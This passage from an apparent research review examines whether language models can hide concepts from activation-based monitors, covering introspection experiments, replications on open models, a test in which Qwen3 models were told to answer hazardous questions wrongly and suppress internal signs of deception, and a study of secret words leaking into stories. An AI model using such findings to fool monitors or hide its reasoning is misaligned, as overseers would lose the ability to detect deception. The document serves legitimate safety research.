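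A word that ranks first in the middle layers under this lens and disappears by the end may also be a topic the model is keeping track of, not a response it has suppressed. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At one point in the sentence, "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, before the last layers switched to the next piece of the sentence. Similarly, when a model refuses a request about burglary, "burglary" could rank first in the middle layers simply because it is the topic of the request.

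### How far models can control their internal states

A monitor would be less useful if a model could hide a concept from it on instruction. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, and measured how closely the models' activity matched a vector for that word. The match was closer when the models were told to think about the word, but in most of them it stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to. In newer models, the word's representation faded by the last layer.

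Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Jacobian lens. The concept almost never appeared in the readout when the prompt gave no instruction about it. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the prompt said to think about it, and in a smaller share when the prompt said to ignore it. "Don't think about" was less effective than "ignore" at keeping the concept out of the readout.

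Gurnee and colleagues compare the activity that remained under "ignore" with the white bear effect in people. But they found that mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Some or all of the remaining activity may come from the word's presence in the prompt rather than from a failed attempt to suppress the concept.

Two informal replications extended Lindsey's experiment to open models. One tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. In all of them, the instruction to think about a word strengthened its representation, mostly in the second half of the layers. When the models were told not to think about the word, its representation was close to the baseline. The gap between the two conditions showed no clear trend with model size. Since even the smallest models had this gap, it may come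 from a simple attention mechanism and not require awareness of internal states.

The other replication used Gemma 3 27B and added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word. "Don't think" was barely different from this condition, so there was little sign of a white bear effect. The size of the "think" effect depended heavily on the measure. It was small with word vectors but large when a second model translated the activity into text and a judge scored how clearly the text referred to the word. The scores out of 100 were 54.4 for "think", 1.2 for "don't think" and 0.04 for no mention.

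In Gemma, the word's representation was strongest where the word could plausibly come next, such as after "the", so part of the signal may reflect a readiness to say the word. The model failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 "think" trials, usually because it added the word. The analysis excluded these trials.

A model that can control an irrelevant word may still be unable to hide what it is doing. The researchers who tested the 14 models also told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to give wrong answers on purpose to questions about hazardous subjects, then added an instruction to suppress any internal signs of deception. The models kept giving wrong answers, and a probe for deception worked at least about as well as it had without the added instruction.

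A likely reason is that a model can copy a sentence about a painting without representing citrus fruits, but can't write a burglary guide without representing burglary. A model might more easily trigger false alarms by representing a harmful concept during harmless work, which could make a monitor useless. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable.

### Hidden concepts can leak into long texts

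A model's output can sometimes reveal a concept that the model has kept out of its wording. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of each model then read two stories and had to choose the one written with a particular secret word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

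| Model | Correct choices, "don't reveal" | Correct choices, "actively hide" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The secret word never appeared in a story, but related ideas did. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

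The second column shows the results when the instruction also told the model to avoid related themes and images. Most scores fell far below 50% because the models moved so far away from the secret that the reader usually chose the other story. This means the stories still contained information about the secret. For GPT-5.4, reversing every choice would give 91% accuracy. However, to use this information, someone would have to know that the model was avoiding the word, and the instruction did make the exact word much harder to guess.

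The instruction not to reveal the word helped most models conceal it. Without it, readers identified the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models in that comparison. For Opus, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction. The word also leaked more when it was in the user's message than in the system prompt.

Leakage was greater in larger models. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 84%. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to the prompt and can write more varied stories, so the secret can influence more choices of setting and imagery. They didn't look at the models' internal activity, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

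These results show that suppressing a word at each token doesn't remove its influence on the whole text. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, largely because models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was. Ordinary refusals are also short and formulaic, so they probably reveal little about any answer the model suppressed. A long reply that discusses a dangerous topic but leaves out the details might reveal more. However, Holtzman and West tested only single words supplied in the prompt, and an answer the model formed itself might leave different traces.
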